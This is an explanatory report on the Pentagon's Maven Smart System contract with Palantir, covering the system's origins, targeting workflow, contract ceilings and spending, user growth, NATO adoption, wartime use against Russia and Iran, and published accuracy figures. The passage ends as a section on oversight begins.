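# The Pentagon's Maven Smart System contract with Palantir

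## What is the Maven Smart System, and how does it work?

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a software platform that the US military uses to combine intelligence data on one map, find targets and plan strikes. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, sells it to the Pentagon under a five-year contract. The Army awarded the contract in May 2024 at a value of up to $480 million, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million to the contract's ceiling, the most the government may order, bringing it to $1.275 billion. The new ceiling runs through May 2029, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System*.

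Researchers class MSS as a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks options for a person who decides, rather than a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, applied the term to MSS after interviewing the soldiers and contractors who developed it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such a system. It takes in many kinds of data, extracts what each user needs, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives everyone the same body of knowledge, and connects to existing systems so that nobody has to retype anything. Automating the steps that follow a decision deserves the most attention because the software then does more than inform a commander.

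By early 2026, all 11 combatant commands held MSS licenses. Each of these headquarters directs US operations in a region, such as Europe, or a function, such as transport. The system had more than 100,000 users by September, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

### From Project Maven to MSS

MSS grew out of Project Maven, a narrower effort. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work created the Project Maven team on April 26, 2017, to speed up the Pentagon's use of machine learning. Its first task, set out in his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), was to field software that would take over some or all of the work of analyzing drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Cameron Stanley, who once led Project Maven and now heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital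 and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), writes in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching such video for small anomalies.

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, at first wanted software that could recognize 38 classes of object and so let one analyst do the work of two or three. He said in a 2017 Department of Defense news article, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon."

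Google supplied image-analysis tools under a contract it signed in September 2017. In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and a dozen employees later resigned, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025 and has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

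Palantir joined shortly after Google left and has been the main industry partner ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that the defense contractor ECS Federal recruited and coordinated for the effort. Palantir was at one point among those companies. It later became joint lead contractor and the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software, so much of the AI in MSS comes from other companies.

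During these years, the project's focus shifted from detection to workflow. Stanley calls the original idea, that software could sift video faster than people, "correct but insufficient." Good detections were of little use to staff who shared them in PowerPoint slides and switched between eight unconnected screens. The project worked on this problem with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, which first tried MSS in August 2020. That test did not go especially well. Over the next two years, engineers sat with soldiers during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon and revised the software in 90-day cycles. By 2022, the corps had made MSS central to its targeting.

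### Two programs with one name

Around 2022, the Pentagon divided Project Maven among three offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite and aerial imagery, took the geospatial work, including the detection models. The CDAO paid for the MSS licenses and managed the text-processing functions, according to CSIS. The undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security handled oversight, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* (2023).

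Since that division, people have used "Maven" for two things. NGA Maven is a government program that produces models for finding objects in imagery, runs them and passes on the results. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's own description, says the agency took over the geospatial part in January 2023 and that the detections go into "multiple other platforms." MSS, one of those platforms, is a commercial product that draws on many sources besides NGA's.

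MSS and NGA Maven are easy to confuse. NGA also administered MSS until Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, in a March 2026 memo, ordered that work moved to the CDAO. In a 2024 press release, Palantir described MSS as part of NGA's "Maven AI infrastructure." Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described MSS to MeriTalk as a tool for detecting and identifying objects in drone and satellite imagery, which fits NGA Maven far better. The confusion also affects user counts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute the figure of 20,000 users in 2025 to Maven, while CSIS attributes it to MSS.

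The official status of NGA Maven and MSS is also easy to mix up. According to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*, NGA Maven became a program of record, meaning a program with its own line in the defense budget, on November 7, 2023. Feinberg ordered the same status for MSS in his memo more than two years later. The order's effect on NGA Maven is less clear. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, thinks the memo changes nothing for NGA Maven in theory, but she told DefenseScoop that she intended to check.

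### One target, step by step

The fullest public demonstration of MSS is a talk that Stanley gave in March 2026 at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference. The Pentagon posted the ten-minute video on DVIDS as *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026), and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes the main steps. A former senior defense official described the talk to DefenseScoop as an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not cover everything MSS does and left viewers with the false idea that AI was running the war with Iran. The talk is good evidence of how the software is meant to work, but weaker evidence of how a headquarters uses it under pressure.

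MSS first brings data together on a map. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports come in different formats from systems built by different makers. Data integration converts these into records with a common form, so that a radar track and a video frame showing the same truck can appear at the same spot. Much of this work is ordinary software engineering rather than machine learning, but it may be the larger part of what Palantir contributes. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into MSS in 2024, according to Manson's reporting as CSIS relays it. Users choose which kinds of data to display, and the software limits what each person can see by role and clearance. Outsiders know little about which sources each command connects, and Palantir declined to tell reporters in 2024 which military systems MSS draws on.

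The next step is detection, which uses computer vision, the oldest AI in the system. People label objects in large numbers of images, and developers train a model on those examples until it can pick out similar objects in new images. Each detection marks an object and gives its type and location. MSS shows possible targets inside yellow boxes. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how detections from satellite imagery reach the whole staff at once as a live layer on the map. The models look for objects such as towed artillery, radars and ships.

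A detection is the model's label for what an object looks like. The model does not determine whether the object is hostile or whether anyone may lawfully strike it. According to CSIS, analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels, which can be unreliable. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. In his talk, Stanley did not give error rates or say how long an analyst looks at a detection before passing it on.

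The user then moves the detection into a targeting workflow, an action Stanley described as "left click, right click, left click." The software turns the marked object into an item that moves through each stage of decision, so staff no longer copy details between eight or nine systems. Staff must do much more than click, however. In the exercises Probasco studied, they had to confirm what the object was, fix its location, discard anything that was not a lawful target, rank the rest and obtain approval from the chain of command. Staff send the request for approval through MSS. Stanley did not discuss these judgments, so it is unclear from the talk who makes them, in what order, or how often someone rejects a target.

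Once a target is in the workflow, MSS proposes courses of action, or ways to strike it. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft, artillery or other weapons within reach. According to CSIS, users can compare constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS also says that MSS displays information about civilian populations, but it does not explain whether expected harm to civilians affects the ranking. This omission matters because a person in a hurry will tend to start from the top of the list.

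A person selects one of the options and orders the strike from the same screen. The user can then watch the result through surveillance feeds, and staff can store their damage assessment in the system. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and nothing in the demonstration contradicts this. But neither he nor Stanley explained whether the order goes straight to a crew, who may still refuse it, or how many approvals it needs.

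### What language models add

Large language models came later and run in MSS through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Training on large amounts of text lets them answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language, whereas vision models only mark and name objects in images. Anthropic's Claude had powered these functions up to the time of the CSIS overview, but the Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic and ordered contractors to remove its models.

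CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, says staff can use language models to query documents they upload, build assistants for particular jobs, and speed up the clearing of intelligence for release to allies. Other uses are closer to the decision to strike. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, and help develop courses of action. An error in this work would be harder to catch than a wrong label on a truck, which an analyst can check against the picture. How often staff use the models this way is not public. Stanley did not mention language models in his demonstration, and CSIS does not link them to the ranking of weapons.

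### A shared picture or a command system

For years, MSS was usually described as a shared picture of the battlefield. Everyone looks at the same map of friendly and suspected enemy units, and commanders issue orders by other means. A command-and-control platform is also used to give the orders. Staff use it to assign a target to a unit, the commander uses it to approve the strike, and the unit receives its instructions through it.

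In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, the former official called these "two fundamentally different things." Previously, MSS had produced targets and staff had handed them to people for review. The official worried that the military could now start "doing targeting off of it," and called that "a big deal." This contrast conflates sending orders through MSS with removing human review. The first does not by itself cause the second, and in Stanley's demonstration a person still chose the option. It does remove the handover between systems, which is slow and clumsy but gives somebody a reason to look again.

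The official spoke of this as a possibility, but the Pentagon says it is well under way. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that his office and US European Command were turning MSS into a "unified, AI-powered command and control capability" to replace the command's older shared map. Budget documents for fiscal 2027 set out a plan to bring command-and-control software "onto a single pane of glass" within a year, DefenseScoop reported. By September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) called MSS a command-and-control system that had already replaced "six, eight, ten" others and was spreading into logistics and budgeting.

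This is part of a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's concept for linking sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services and with allies. No single product provides all of it. Feinberg's memo raised the option of placing MSS permanently under a CJADC2 office. The former official favored giving the plan one accountable manager but thought this also carried a commercial risk, because the Pentagon would be locked in to Palantir "for a decade" if MSS became the platform on which all the others depend.

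## What did the contract buy, and why was its ceiling raised?

The main MSS contract, numbered W911QX-24-D-0012, is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. In an IDIQ contract, the government and the company agree on terms, an end date and a ceiling, and the government then buys through separate orders. Each order legally commits money, which is called an obligation. The ceiling commits the government to very little. On the day it announced the MSS award, the Pentagon also announced ten IDIQ contracts for countering weapons of mass destruction, which shared a $4 billion ceiling but guaranteed only $50,000 each, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024). The MSS notice on the same page mentions no guaranteed minimum and leaves funding to be set with each order.

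The Army Contracting Command awarded the contract and the CDAO funds it, according to HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract records. The military can place orders until May 28, 2029. The contract has a firm fixed price, so Palantir must deliver each order for the agreed sum and absorb any extra cost. The agreed price may still not be a good one, and the public notices give no price per license to judge it by.

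The Pentagon called the purchase "the Maven Smart System prototype" in its 2024 notice and software licenses in its 2025 notice. The government's summary of the contract covers both, listing production of the system and development of a prototype user interface. Users mostly received access to software that Palantir continues to own and update. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reported that the first order, worth $153 million, was meant to expand the number of licenses from the hundreds. Albon reported that the contract would bring in thousands of users at five combatant commands. Palantir executives named these as Central Command, European Command, Indo-Pacific Command, Northern Command (with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command) and Transportation Command.

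### Why Palantir was the only bidder

The government awarded this contract without competition. HigherGov lists it as sole source, with one bid, and gives the reason as "follow-on contract." Palantir first built MSS for the Pentagon under an "other transaction" agreement, a type of deal that Congress exempted from most procurement rules so that the military could try out new technology quickly. Federal law lets the Pentagon give the maker of a successful prototype a production contract without a new competition, provided that it chose the maker competitively in the first place. Any competition for MSS therefore took place at the prototype stage, when the system was much smaller. HigherGov's entry does not show how many companies competed at that stage.

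The Pentagon's announcement seems to contradict this, but it is not evidence of a competition. Its sentence "One bid was solicited via the internet with one received" could be read as describing an open call that only Palantir answered, but it looks like stock wording for how the Army sent out its request. The Army's notices for competed contracts on the same page use the plural "bids" and list between two and 13 of them. The Army also used nearly the same sentence in 2025 for a much larger Palantir contract, which HigherGov lists as sole source on the ground that only one company could provide the product.

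### The $795 million increase

On May 20, 2025, less than a year after the award, the Army added $795 million to the contract's ceiling for "Maven Smart System software licenses," raising it by 166% to $1.275 billion. The end date stayed the same, according to the Pentagon notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7.5 MILLION AND ABOVE*. The modification only raised the limit on what the Pentagon could order, although Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, wrote that the Pentagon was "set to increase spending."

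DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract to more than $1B* quotes two officials who gave different reasons for the increase. A defense official said that combatant commands had "increased their use of MSS to command and control dynamic operations," and that the CDAO and the Army were responding to this growing demand. An Army official said that the Army had raised the ceiling "in anticipation of future demand to support Army readiness." The Army official added that having the contract in place ahead of time would shorten the wait for licenses, and that "no acquisition decisions have been made."

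The defense official described existing demand from headquarters that direct operations for all the services, while the Army official described possible later demand from one service. Both reasons can be true, since a ceiling has to cover current users and any who join before 2029. The spending records allow a rough check of how much of the increase each reason could explain.

### How much the Pentagon has ordered

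HigherGov's record, last modified on September 22, 2025, correctly lists "total obligated" as $292.7 million, but a summary higher up gives the amount obligated as $328.9 million. The larger figure is the full value of the orders placed so far, and it exceeds the smaller one by exactly the $36.2 million that the record lists as backlog. HigherGov's statement that the Pentagon had used 23% of the ceiling also fits only the smaller figure. Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC* (2026), a copy of the entry in USAspending, the government's public spending database, confirms that figure, listing $292,680,689 in obligations, all under the first order.

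That first order had therefore nearly doubled from its initial $153 million. It covered about two years of work, through May 31, 2026. At that rate, the Pentagon would obligate about $730 million over five years. That is well above the original ceiling of $480 million, so the Pentagon would have needed to raise the limit even if use had stopped growing. It is also more than $500 million below the new ceiling, so the size of the increase makes sense only if officials expected much more use. This estimate is rough because it relies on a total from four months after the increase and assumes that the money was spread evenly over the two years.

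Newer figures are hard to find. Voidly retrieved its copy on June 7, 2026, but the latest action it lists is from September 15, 2025. The copy does not show what the Pentagon ordered during the war with Iran or what happened when the first order reached its end date.

A second contract also paid for MSS. In September 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $99.8 million to extend access to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). The contract covers user licenses, along with some software support and hardware, and runs until September 2029, Defense Daily reported. Maher linked it to growing demand that Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, had described after the first deployments at the combatant commands. Clark had an obvious interest in saying demand was growing,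 but the Army's orders support her claim. By September 2025, one year into the five-year contract, the Army had obligated $70.7 million, or 71% of the ceiling, according to Voidly's copy of the record.

This may help explain why the Army official spoke of "Army readiness." The services' own contract was approaching its ceiling, and the larger contract would have given them another way to order licenses. However, neither official's published remarks mention the smaller contract. By September 2025, the government had obligated about $363 million under the two contracts, whose ceilings totaled almost $1.4 billion.

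### The move to the Army's enterprise agreement

The Pentagon may never use the rest of the $1.275 billion. On July 31, 2025, ten weeks after the increase, the Army signed a single enterprise agreement covering all of Palantir's commercial products. It merged 75 existing contracts, 15 held directly by Palantir and 60 related ones, according to the U.S. Army (2025). The agreement runs for up to ten years and has a ceiling of $10 billion, which the Army says it is not committed to spending. Other parts of the Pentagon can also buy through it. By combining its purchases, the Army gets volume discounts and no longer pays reseller fees. The agreement came four months after the Army canceled plans for a $10 billion software development contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

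In his memo of March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to move all MSS contracts to this agreement. The order was one of almost two dozen instructions for making MSS a program of record by the end of September. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "streamline acquisition" and create clear lines of accountability. DefenseScoop reported that the memo transferred NGA's administrative work to the CDAO, and its job of authorizing MSS and its cloud systems to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Feinberg let the research office adjust the deadlines if any step threatened to disrupt the system for its users.

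Some buyers made small MSS purchases through the enterprise agreement before Feinberg made it mandatory. In January 2026 the Army Sustainment Command placed a one-year MSS order worth up to $3.2 million, also without competition, according to HigherGov. A week before the memo, the Army ordered on-site MSS support for its Fifth Corps at Fort Knox for $188,093, according to Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox*.

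No public announcement confirms that the Pentagon met the September deadline. Probasco had called the timeline "aggressive" for a program that had grown so quickly. In August, the Pentagon said it was still evaluating "programmatic options" for giving troops command-and-control software at the best value, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push*. By then it had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, a former special operations and intelligence officer who had commanded a military intelligence brigade, to run the MSS program within the CDAO. Unnamed sources told DefenseScoop that she was also leading work on a proposed office that would combine MSS with the CDAO's Edge Data Mesh in a new platform for CJADC2.

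### One year's request, larger than the five-year ceiling

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. That is more than the contract's ceiling for the five years to May 2029. The money would come from the Mission Command Applications budget line, which also covers other command-and-control work. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on this line in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. It asked for more than $2 billion for 2027 and plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’*.

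Budget officials attributed the jump to the change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. A program of record brings together money that commands and services might otherwise spend from their own budgets, so part of the jump may reflect a change in where the Pentagon records its costs rather than growth in use. The published figures do not separate the two. Palantir would not receive all of the money in the budget line, which also pays for cloud computing, engineers to connect new data sources, and other companies that build applications to run on MSS.

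Accounts of the budget also give a figure of $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a separate system for sharing targeting data across the services. That figure covers one year. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists it as part of the fiscal 2027 request and does not mark it as multi-year, though it marks another AI item in the same list that way. Under the budget plans, Mission Command Applications alone would cost more than $9.6 billion from 2027 through 2031, so $2.3 billion cannot be a five-year total for MSS and a second program.

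Congress has to act before any of this becomes available, and as of November 15, 2026, the $1.5 billion was still only a request. Congress normally passes one law that authorizes defense programs and another that provides the money. As of September, it had not passed the authorization law for fiscal 2027 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in June by 34 votes to 27 and sent it to the full House (Ripon Advance, *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's version was still a committee draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

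### Speed and dependence on one supplier

The main argument for buying MSS this way is speed. Under a contract with a high ceiling, a command can order licenses without waiting for the Army to negotiate a new agreement. This matters most in a crisis, when the number of users may rise within weeks. Licensing also leaves development to Palantir. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that he would rather pay for a license than own the software, because then "we can just iterate inside of that license period," Defense One reported. He added that newer buying methods had cut the time needed to choose a vendor "from months to single-digit days."

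The Pentagon can sometimes buy quickly without giving up competition, though. Stanley's example was Tradewinds, the Pentagon's online marketplace, where companies present products in five-minute videos. He said this "satisfies the competitive requirement." The Army's $99.8 million MSS contract came through Tradewinds, according to HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024). Five-minute videos provide only limited competition, but they let other companies put forward a product, which the main contract and the enterprise agreement did not.

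Without rival offers, the Pentagon has little to compare Palantir's price with. The Army's volume discounts lower the bill, but Palantir sets the prices being discounted. The legal reason for the enterprise agreement, that only one company can provide the product, is true of almost any proprietary software. A competition would test whether another company's product could do the same job, but the Pentagon has less reason to find out each time it extends the existing arrangement.

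Switching also becomes harder as MSS spreads, because commands connect their data to it, train staff on it and stop using the systems it replaces. Paying other companies to build applications for MSS would bring some competition into the program, but those applications would also depend on Palantir's platform. The former senior official who warned that the Pentagon could be locked in for a decade was worried about this kind of dependence.

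Probasco has a simpler explanation for the program's growth: "the reason it's growing, in my opinion, is because people like it." Her research with the soldiers who helped develop MSS gives some support to this view, and the pace of orders is consistent with it. But most MSS users do not pay for it, so their approval is weak evidence about whether the Pentagon could have paid less or found something better.

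Not all of the Pentagon's spending on Palantir is for MSS. Feinberg's August 2026 memo, "Funding Palantir," provides up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027, but it concerns the defense industrial base and does not mention Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*.

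## Who uses the system, and how well does it work?

In 2024 the Pentagon bought MSS for five combatant commands and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers. All 11 commands now have it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard among Maven's users. Harper reported that James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was also extending MSS to the National Guard Bureau. Some Guard members had access earlier. A photograph in Janes, a defense publication, shows a member of the Alaska National Guard demonstrating the software in July 2025.

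The Marine Corps has published the most detail on how a service adopted MSS. Its leaders approved a request from a California-based force in March 2025 and finalized a license with Palantir that August. The license gave access to "all Marines," according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The narrower instructions that followed a day later, *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), opened MSS to a long list of commands, but only on the military's Secret-level network, and left the reserves for later.

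The Marine Corps lifted those limits on October 1, 2026. Marines in the listed commands, now including the reserves, can get accounts on any network they have permission to use. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who said this covered the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The Marine Corps did not immediately answer Vincent's question about the price.

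Far fewer Marines use MSS than are allowed to. About 5,500 used it in the month before a training summit in August 2026, a small fraction of the service a year after the first license (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Some of them had little choice, because the Marine Corps had replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with an MSS application called ODIN (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*).

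### How many users

Officials have given three user counts for the whole military.

| Date | Users | Official | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Frank Whitworth, then NGA director | DefenseScoop |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol | Harper |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | James Mazol | Harper |

These counts may not be comparable. Whitworth counted active Maven users across more than 35 software tools, so his 20,000 probably included people who saw NGA Maven's detections in other software and never opened MSS. Mazol spoke of "people using Maven" in a discussion of MSS and did not define a user. If his figures cover MSS alone, the number of MSS users may have grown even faster than the fivefold rise in the table suggests. CSIS also estimated about 80,000 users in 2026, but this is not an independent count because it starts from Whitworth's figure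 and applies Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. The war may well have brought in users, but on these rough figures growth was no faster after January 2026 than before. The number of users rose two and a half times in the eight months to January and doubled in the next eight.

### NATO's version

NATO has its own version, MSS NATO. The alliance's technology agency, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), completed the purchase from Palantir on March 25, 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's military operations, uses the system, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency bought the software to combine intelligence, find targets, follow events on the battlefield, and plan and decide faster.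 Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reported that the purchase's value was undisclosed.

The rollout has taken longer than early statements suggested. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO's largest exercises, described MSS NATO as deployed across Allied Command Operations. Seven months later, Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes that NATO was still extending it to all its operational headquarters. The headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, already had it, and Morley's own in Norfolk, Virginia, would start integrating it in April or May 2026.

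NATO bought MSS NATO under a separate contract, so the purchase should not count toward the US contract's ceiling. There is no public evidence that it led the Pentagon to raise that ceiling eight weeks later. Both officials who explained the increase cited demand from US forces, and DefenseScoop mentions the NATO deal only as a separate sale.

### The wars in Ukraine and Iran

The US military first used MSS in a large conventional war after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By May of that year, the 18th Airborne Corps was using it to find possible Russian targets, which it called "points of interest." The corps passed their locations to Ukrainian forces, who carried out any strikes. According to Kraus, it sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest.

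US forces carried out the strikes themselves in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Harper, Stanley said in September that Maven had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, but the pace was uneven. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, according to officials cited by Terrill. The remaining 34 days would then have averaged about 320 a day.

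If Stanley's count is right, US forces kept up a very high pace for more than five weeks. It is harder to tell how much MSS contributed to that pace. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but does not explain the comparison. Manson was more cautious in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, saying that a thousand targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI." The pace would also depend on the number of aircraft and missiles in the region and on any target lists that planners had drawn up before the war. Central Command acknowledged using a variety of AI tools without naming MSS, though Manson established through her own reporting that MSS was one of them.

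The 13,000 figure counts all targets struck, including any that were wrongly identified, so it doesn't measure accuracy. It is also unclear how many of those targets AI proposed. Stanley could have said that Maven helped even if staff had found a target by other means and used MSS only to choose a weapon and request approval. To judge the software's part, outsiders would need to know how many proposed targets staff rejected. Manson told Hendrix that the military would also have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

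MSS can apparently handle far more targets than US forces struck. Manson said it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). CSIS attributes the same fivefold gain to an anonymous NGA official in her book, so the claim may come from a single person, and it is unclear from either account what "process" means. If the figure is right, strikes on an average day in Iran used about 7% of the system's capacity, and something other than the software's speed limited their number. Manson also warned that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

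### The 20-person targeting cell

The best-known measure of MSS's performance comes from exercises held before the war with Iran. In an August 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco reported that about 20 people using MSS had matched the performance of a US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed corps members, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

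CSET did the analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Neither organization sells MSS, which makes their result more credible than a claim by Palantir. But the laboratory was among the organizations that began working with Cukor in 2018 on a display platform for Maven, Kraus writes, before Palantir's prototype largely won out. The people CSET interviewed also had reasons to think well of the system, since many of them had helped build it.

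A hundredfold difference in staff is too large to dismiss, but MSS may not account for all of it. The 2003 cell worked in a real war against an enemy that could hide and shoot back, while the corps was firing at practice targets. Satellites, computers and communications also improved in the two decades between them. Probasco's study does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either group, so the smaller team may have been as fast as the larger one but made more or fewer mistakes.

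Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco presents the goal as a hope, and the study contains no evidence that anyone has achieved it.

### How often the software is right

The public figures on detection accuracy all predate 2025. The oldest cover Somalia, where Project Maven first fielded its models in 2017. More than half of the detections there were wrong, according to Kraus. The models also assessed each video frame separately, so the mark around an object flickered, which distracted analysts so much that they stopped using the software. They started using it again after Project Maven sent someone to work alongside them. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

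Bloomberg reported the most widely quoted accuracy figures, which York (2024) relays in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's models did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. The drop in snow fits what soldiers noticed about weather in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. York does not give the number of images in the test or the soldiers' accuracy in snow.

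These figures seem to measure different errors, so the change from under 50% in Somalia to 60% a few years later isn't evidence of progress. The Somalia figure is about how often the model was wrong when it marked something, while the tank figures appear to be about how often it recognized a tank that was really there. A model that found 60 out of 100 tanks would score 60% even if it had also labeled 200 trucks as tanks. The tank figures leave out such false labels, which are the more dangerous error when the next step may be a strike.

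Comparing soldiers with software also leaves out the analyst who is supposed to review what the model finds in MSS. The two together could do better than either alone if the model detects things the analyst would miss and the analyst rejects its mistakes, but they could do worse than a soldier working alone if the analyst approves labels without properly checking them. In a passage Kraus quotes from Manson's book, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." None of the published figures measure the analyst and the model together.

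No later accuracy test appears to be public. CSIS wrote in 2026 that performance had "improved dramatically" by all accounts, but gave no numbers. The 60% figure is probably out of date, since developers have had more than two years to improve the models. Probasco says the program hired a company called MORSE to test the software continuously, so the Pentagon almost certainly has newer results. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much the models have improved or whether they still do badly in snow.

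Maven's algorithms have also had problems in new settings. Manson told Hendrix about an effort to put them on small drone boats to recognize Chinese ships. Spray on the camera lens sometimes made the software lose track of a vessel, and engineers had trouble getting the algorithms to run on the boats at all.

### Logistics, and the limits officials admit

The Pentagon is now adding data on supplies, force readiness and budgets to MSS. Stanley said in September 2026 that the military was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting those uses to its supply chains, Harper reported. Defense One reported that the war with Iran showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations using a 90-day picture of its munitions. Stanley questioned whether the supply chains could support strikes at the Iran campaign's pace for months or years.

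Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that because MSS speeds up targeting, artillery units using it will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too. They studied how similar software could help with resupply and with planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. In both cases they found that writing the software would be easier than getting the data, much of which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets. The tools they describe do not exist yet, so the savings they expect are projections.

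Computing power is another limit. Mazol called it "one of our biggest challenges," because the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program that would provide secure data centers that the government owns and contractors run. The shortage could affect accuracy as well as growth, since developers often correct a model's failures by retraining it on new images, and many military images are classified.

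New software is also slow to reach users. Stanley said the process, from inviting proposals to getting permission to run the software on military networks, "could be 18 months," Defense One reported. He called the permission stage a bottleneck, and his office is testing whether AI can speed it up.

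## Who oversees the system, and what is disputed about AI targeting?

The law of armed conflict covers every strike that US military staff plan with MSS, but Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, probably does not apply to the system.

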